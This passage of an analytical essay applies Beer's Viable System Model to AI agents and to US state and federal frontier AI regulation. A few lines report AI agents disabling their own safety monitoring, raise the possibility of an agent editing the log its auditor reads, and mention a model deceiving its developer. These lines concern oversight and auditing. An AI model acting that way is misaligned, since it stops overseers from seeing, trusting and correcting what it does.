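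Cohesion does not require the two reporting deadlines to match. If both run from the same moment, a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The difference may even be useful, because regulators could compare reports to see whether quicker ones give earlier warning or just contain less information.

The case for a uniform definition of an incident is stronger. If one state requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and another does not, the two states' incident counts are not comparable. States also need to warn each other, because a stolen model is as dangerous in Ohio as in New York, and a report to New York helps Ohio only if somebody passes it on. Developers can already coordinate the paperwork themselves by designing one procedure that meets every state's rules, but this does not create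 a national warning system. The missing level is a body that receives all the reports and warns every state.

Safety frameworks need less coordination, because one document can satisfy several states as long as their requirements don't conflict. States have little reason to require different accounts of the same model. Common headings would still make it easier to compare developers.

Illinois's audits are the best candidate for local variation, because nobody knows yet whether annual audits of AI developers will find serious faults, and other states can wait for the results before deciding whether to copy them. But a developer usually offers the same model across the country, so an audit for Illinois in effect covers what Californians use too. If ten states each required an audit to a different standard, developers would pay for ten audits of much the same thing. The states could avoid that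 by recognising one another's auditors.

States could agree on the common definitions, the shared alarm and the recognition of auditors without an act of Congress. In Beer's terms, their agreement would provide System Two and part of System Three Star, but not a System Three that could stop a dangerous model nationwide.

### The state of federal pre-emption

Congress could create that power, and it could also override (pre-empt) the state laws. By 29 November 2026 it had passed no statute that did so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration had tried other routes. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal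 Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to pre-empt state law.

Federal pressure may affect state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were pending. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

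The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes several functions that the state laws cannot perform for the whole country. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports, keep a register of developers and license independent verifiers. Large developers would undergo annual audits, and the very largest would also have to give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This fits Beer's rule well, because the intervention would have to be justified again to continue.

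As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and enforce penalties. A state would thus lose participatory autonomy over developers but gain some consequential autonomy, because even a state without a frontier law could obtain reports and act on them.

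Trahan has since moved towards preserving state authority. On 19 November her office called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. The House will have a Democratic majority from January 2027. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The scope of any pre-emption therefore remains undecided.

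### One national rule or several

The best argument for a single national rule is that frontier models and their worst dangers cross state borders. A model that helps somebody attack a power grid can do so anywhere, so a gap in one state's law exposes people in the others. A single regulator could also gather scarce technical staff and respond to a warning without waiting for several states to agree. The existing arrangement is also less democratic in one respect, because Illinois voters can in effect set audit rules for a model used by people who can't vote there. Obernolte's office adds in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

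The best argument for state variation is that regulators have little experience of frontier AI, and a mistaken national rule applies everywhere at once. Different state rules can be compared, and they give the country a wider range of responses, which, by Ashby's law, helps when disturbances are hard to foresee. States have also moved faster. ABC News, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to. If Congress barred state audit rules before 2028, Illinois's experiment would end before producing any results. National audits might replace it, but nobody could compare states that required audits with states that did not.

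The two arguments apply to different functions, which makes a mixed arrangement attractive. The definition of an incident, the national alarm and the power to suspend a model work better if they are uniform. Deadlines and new kinds of audit can vary, at least until the states learn which versions work. A federal floor comes close to this, but somebody has to decide which laws are more protective. A brief report within 72 hours may protect people better when thieves have just stolen a model, while a fuller report within 15 days may be better for understanding why a model deceived its developer. Two states could also exceed the floor in ways that are expensive to comply with together.

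Beer's rule of minimum intervention helps sort these functions, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Someone who thinks the national system exists to keep American developers ahead will see a second audit regime as a threat to it, while someone who thinks it exists to prevent catastrophes may welcome a second auditor, who can catch what the first one missed. The rule also leaves open whose cohesion should come first. Illinois is part of a larger system, but it is also a system with its own residents to protect, and a law that holds the national market together could prevent the state from doing what its voters asked.

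## Testing whether AI agents and governments fit the model

Applying Beer's rules to AI agents and governments makes sense only if they resemble the systems he developed the rules for. Beer claimed more than a resemblance when he wrote in 1989 that he compared organisms with organisations "not by way of analogy", because his rules accounted for viability in "any survival-worthy system at all".

He regarded analogy as an early stage of building a model. An observer notices that a firm's reports are like nerve signals, describes both systems formally, and then looks for relations that hold in both. A mapping that keeps those relations while merging some of the elements is a homomorphism. For addition, this means

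f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂).

Suppose f converts kilograms of flour into their cost in pounds sterling at a fixed price. The bakery company gets the same total whether it adds up the flour and then prices it, or prices each bakery's flour and then adds up the bills. If it keeps only the total, it can't work out what each bakery used. Beer was looking for an isomorphism, in which the selected elements correspond one to one, so none are merged.

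A mapping between two systems is easy to find, but it doesn't show that they share a structure. Beer liked Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if one cares only about extension in space and time. Kellogg's description of Git as Strix's System Two is also a mapping. To show that Strix shares the structure of Beer's model, someone would have to use the model to predict what would happen if Kellogg removed Git, for example that two processes would start undoing each other's changes, and then check.

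Beer's evidence was that the model had held in very different systems. Richard Foss, for example, had mapped it onto cells, annual plants and honeybee colonies. But Thomas, who mostly defends Beer, finds it hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model for a social organisation, because such organisations depend on so many outside conditions. If a bakery chain with all five of the model's functions closes, a defender can attribute the closure to the price of wheat.

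The model could in principle apply to software, since Beer thought the theory might cover "entirely inanimate systems" such as computer networks. But he required every unit of System One to be a viable system itself, and many AI agents would not meet that requirement.

### What the model requires of a unit

A viable unit maintains itself. A bakery earns money from customers and spends it on flour, wages and oven repairs. An AI agent usually depends on its owner to pay for its computing, restart it after a crash and decide when to replace the model. Dependence alone doesn't disqualify the agent. Beer pointed out that an astronaut needs a space suit, and his classic example of a viable system was an eight-month foetus, which can live independently only if many conditions are met. But the astronaut's body still regulates and repairs itself inside the suit. An agent that earned money and bought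 its own computing time would fit the model better. It would also be harder to switch off, so a company has good reason not to want fully viable agents.

The unit also needs its own purpose and identity. An agent gets both largely from its developer's training and its owner's instructions. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) argues that a trustworthy agent in the full sense must act intentionally, understand the norms that govern it, answer for its actions and bear their consequences. He thinks people meet these conditions and current AI systems do not. He supports this with argument rather than experiment, and whether a model acts intentionally is harder to settle than who bears the consequences. If a bakery agent wrongly tells a customer that a loaf contains no nuts, the company pays the compensation and the agent loses nothing.

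In a resource bargain, both parties must be able to refuse. Andrew Pickering's history of British cybernetics, *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), describes how Beer wanted Systems Three and Four to negotiate. System Four might propose a plan, System Three might reject it because it would overstrain a subsidiary, and the two would exchange revised plans until both accepted one. A bakery agent can do something similar if its designers let it reject a budget and explain that £400 won't cover Saturday's flour. But the threat of losing its freedom may not motivate it, because it has no salary or career to protect. Strix kept its bargain with Kellogg, but it might have responded as quickly to a firmly worded instruction. Taking away an agent's freedom would still limit the company's losses.

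Finally, the unit must report truthfully enough for somebody to audit it. Human units often don't, and Beer found that managers had hidden trouble out of embarrassment or self-interest. A manager who hides spoiled flour can't change what a System Three Star inspector sees, but an agent may be able to edit the log that the auditor reads. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Auditors therefore need evidence that the agent can't alter. The bakery company, for example, could compare its agents' logs with the mill's invoices.

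State governments meet these conditions much more easily. They raise taxes, have constitutions and elected leaders, and bargain over federal money. When critics said that Beer ignored free will, he answered that people can leave a system that oppresses them, as a baker can by resigning. This answer fits states less well. A US state can't leave the union, and its residents would gain little by moving if the same AI models operate everywhere. They have to rely on courts and elections to protect them from excessive constraint.

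### Copies and speed

Ten bakery managers rarely make the same mistake on the same morning, but ten agents running on one model might. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of misreading the day's flour prices. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten misread them is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If the agents are exact copies reading the same page in the same way, they are all right or all wrong, so the chance that all ten misread the prices is 5%. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but copies make their errors together, which leaves no neighbouring bakery with bread to spare.

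Copies can still respond differently to different local conditions, so they keep much of the variety they need for separate problems, but they lack it for a problem that affects them all. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance on a single AI provider a monoculture and recommends mixing models with different weaknesses. The paper, by practitioners at the company Isotopes AI, supports this mainly with argument. It also cites tests by Naik on 78 complex cases, where requiring consensus between two models raised precision from 73.1% to 93.9% and adding a third raised it only to 95.6%. Even different models can share faults, so a company should check whether they make the same mistakes before it relies on their agreement.

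Agents can also work faster than people can oversee them. Beer's second principle of organisation requires the channels between management, operations and environment to carry relevant information faster than its source produces it. His fourth requires this to continue "without hiatus or lags". A manager who reads ten agents' messages once a day satisfies neither principle. Automatic alarms already do part of the metasystem's work. In 1960 Beer proposed far more automation than this, in a factory with an artificial brain that would leave managers to decide which production units to promote or close. But an automatic overseer that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same mistakes.

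### Treating the team as the unit

Supporters of the model can answer many of these objections by drawing the system's boundary around more than the agent. Fletcher and Khan argue that a highly capable System One is not a viable whole, and they suggest that advanced AI may take the form of viable components nested within viable wholes. On this view, the viable unit is the bakery, including its manager, staff and agent. The manager supplies the purpose, answers to the law and gets the agent repaired. Beer allowed for this because he considered the boundaries of any viable system arbitrary.

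The reply fits an agent that works inside a bakery, but it weakens the case for applying Beer's rule of minimum intervention to the agent itself. The rule limits how much head office intervenes in the bakery and doesn't cover how much freedom the bakery should give its agent. The delegation procedure may still work, but the evidence for it then has to come from results, such as fewer faults or shorter queues.

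People could also redraw the boundary after each failure until the conditions are met. A company that relies on this reply should therefore specify the unit in advance and check that the unit's human members do real work instead of approving everything unread.

### Evidence from firms

In *Governance for intelligent organizations*, the management cybernetician Schwaninger (2018) tested the model on human organisations by combining case studies with a large-sample study. Schwaninger concluded that the results corroborated the model and justified high confidence in it.

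A case study can trace how a missing function led to trouble, but a researcher who already uses Beer's categories is likely to see them in the case. A large sample can show whether organisations with stronger versions of the five functions tend to do better. Such a correlation would be some evidence that the model is relevant to performance, but it wouldn't show that the functions caused the success. Prosperous firms can afford planners and auditors, and managers who are pleased with their firm may rate everything about it highly. Firms that have collapsed are also hard to survey. Even evidence that the functions cause success in human firms wouldn't show that they help a group of AI agents.

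### An experiment with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, report the most detailed experiment on how to organise AI agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated until they reached a consensus. In centralised teams, an orchestrating agent divided up the work and checked it. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but the workers could exchange some messages.

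Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same so that differences in performance would come from how the agents were organised. The table gives a single agent's average success rate on five kinds of task and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
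|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can study operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could see both, and used much of its budget on messages. On a sixth kind of task, operating a computer through typed commands, central coordination reduced success by 19.2%, while using independent agents increased it by 1.7%.

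Kim and colleagues estimated how far coordination failures multiplied through a team's work, with a single agent set at 1. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents, so the factor of 17.2 is not a ratio of wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, the error factor had no statistically significant relation to performance.

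Using a team also tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The strongest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may pass that threshold on more kinds of work. A 2026 revision added the software and typed-command tasks, with only 20 examples of each per combination. With those tasks included, the link between having many tools and greater harm from communication overhead was no longer statistically significant.

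These results bear on the narrower question of how much central direction helps, but they don't test Beer's model. The orchestrator combined coordination with control, no team had a separate System Four or Five, and none had to survive in a changing environment. On the planning tasks, giving the whole job to one agent was the better choice, whereas Beer's account might lead a designer to add coordination when the parts of a job depend heavily on one another.

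Vijayaraghavan and colleagues provide some evidence for separate checking. Their commercial system has more than 50 agents, including critics that can veto other agents' work. They report that over 522 sessions it caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, at an overhead of 38.6%. They were evaluating their own product, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also describe an experiment in which Huang and colleagues deliberately introduced faulty agents. A hierarchical team's performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. A company might therefore accept central checking that slows ordinary work if it expects some of its agents to fail badly.

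### Project Cybersyn and the choice of purpose

The main political dispute over Project Cybersyn was about who should choose the purpose, which better performance doesn't settle. Beer and a Chilean team began the project in 1971, after Salvador Allende's government had started to nationalise major companies. Telex machines sent production figures from factories to computers in Santiago. Most plants needed only ten or a dozen measures, one of which used absenteeism to estimate morale. When a figure looked abnormal, the plant's managers were alerted first. If they didn't correct it within an agreed time, an algedonic signal went automatically to the level above.

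The delay gave each plant a chance to solve its own problems, consistent with Beer's rule of minimum intervention. By late 1972 the network covered about 400 enterprises. An operations room was working experimentally by January 1973, but the military coup of 11 September ended the project.

Werner Ulrich, a systems philosopher, argued in 1981 that the model leaves out where purposes come from. In passages that Thomas quotes, he described its ideal as "intrinsic control, but extrinsic motivation". A system might regulate itself well while someone else chose its goals. Ulrich thought that Cybersyn only helped workers become better tools of production, and that despite its socialist aims it came close to "managerial fascism". He also objected to the automatic alarms, because managers who chose which signals to pass upwards could protect their staff from vindictive superiors.

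Beer published a reply in 1983, and in 1989 he referred readers to it for discussion of his favourite story about Allende. In November 1971, Beer was explaining the model to Allende and drew the box for System Five, thinking of the president. Allende said, "at last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer acknowledged that this did not settle who System Five represents, since a president might embody the people or a gang of thugs might take over the presidency. He held that any choice of System Five reflects the observer's own view of the system's purpose, and that the model "does not create the problems that it makes explicit".

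This is a reasonable defence of a diagnostic tool, but much of Ulrich's point still holds. The model requires somebody to fill the box but provides no procedure for choosing who. Beer did try to give the public a channel by designing a dial that television viewers could turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a political speech. Both viewers and politicians would see the combined result. His son built ten of the meters, and fifteen friends tested them in Chile. They soon learned to rig the result by plotting to confuse the speaker, and the government never introduced the device.

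Pickering thinks the critics overlooked Beer's negotiation between levels, which differs from a chain of command. But he accepts that a government could easily switch that negotiation off. During a truckers' strike in October 1972, Allende's government used the network to find shortages and direct the remaining transport without the usual negotiation. In July 1973 Beer received messages from the opposition, which wanted to continue Cybersyn without worker participation. Since Allende's opponents could want the same network, its design did little to guarantee the workers' freedom.

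Thomas argues in defence that Ulrich ignored how poverty restricts freedom. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished, so higher production could give people more choices. Thomas's argument answers the charge that productivity was a worthless goal, but not the question of who chose it. To judge that, Thomas uses a test that isn't part of Beer's model. The philosopher Karl Popper asked whether citizens can remove their government without bloodshed, and in Allende's Chile they could.

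Ulrich's objection applies very differently to AI agents and to federated AI governance. A company wants its flour-ordering agent to regulate itself while people choose its goals, so extrinsic motivation is an advantage. In federated governance, citizens and state governments have a claim to help choose the goals. A government could use a national system for AI incident reports to put pressure on developers it disliked, and well-designed reporting channels would not prevent that.

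### Measuring the limit before a failure

Beer's rule would be most useful if an organisation could tell in advance at what point more autonomy would threaten the whole. This is partly possible for repeated tasks with a clear score. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. But it predicted how often agents would succeed, and a team with a high average success rate can still make a ruinous mistake.

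Rare disasters are much harder to rule out by trial. Suppose the bakery company wants 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a million causes a disaster. If each decision carries the same independent risk, it needs about three million decisions in a row without a disaster, because (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 is about 5%. Its agents make 2,000 decisions a day, so this would take about four years, and the company would probably change the underlying model before then. A government deciding whether to override state AI laws has even less evidence, since it can't repeat the decision across thousands of similar countries.

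Beer believed that a knowledgeable user of the model could find half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so of seeing an organisation. He also proposed teams that would rush to failing organisations, try to save them, and conduct a post-mortem if they couldn't. The teams would have to be quick, because he had seen people rewrite an organisation's history with "breathtaking speed" after it collapsed. The rule on autonomy is especially open to such rewriting, because managers can credit their constraints while the organisation survives and blame either too much freedom or too little after it fails.

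Researchers could test Beer's confidence by asking several trained users to diagnose the same organisations separately, recording their predictions, and comparing them with what happened over the next five years. A company or government could run a smaller test. Before loosening or tightening a constraint, it would write down which signs would show that the whole was losing cohesion, how long it would wait for them, and who would judge. For the bakery agents, the sign might be two depot shortages in a month. For state AI laws, it might be a serious incident that one state knew about but did not report to the others.
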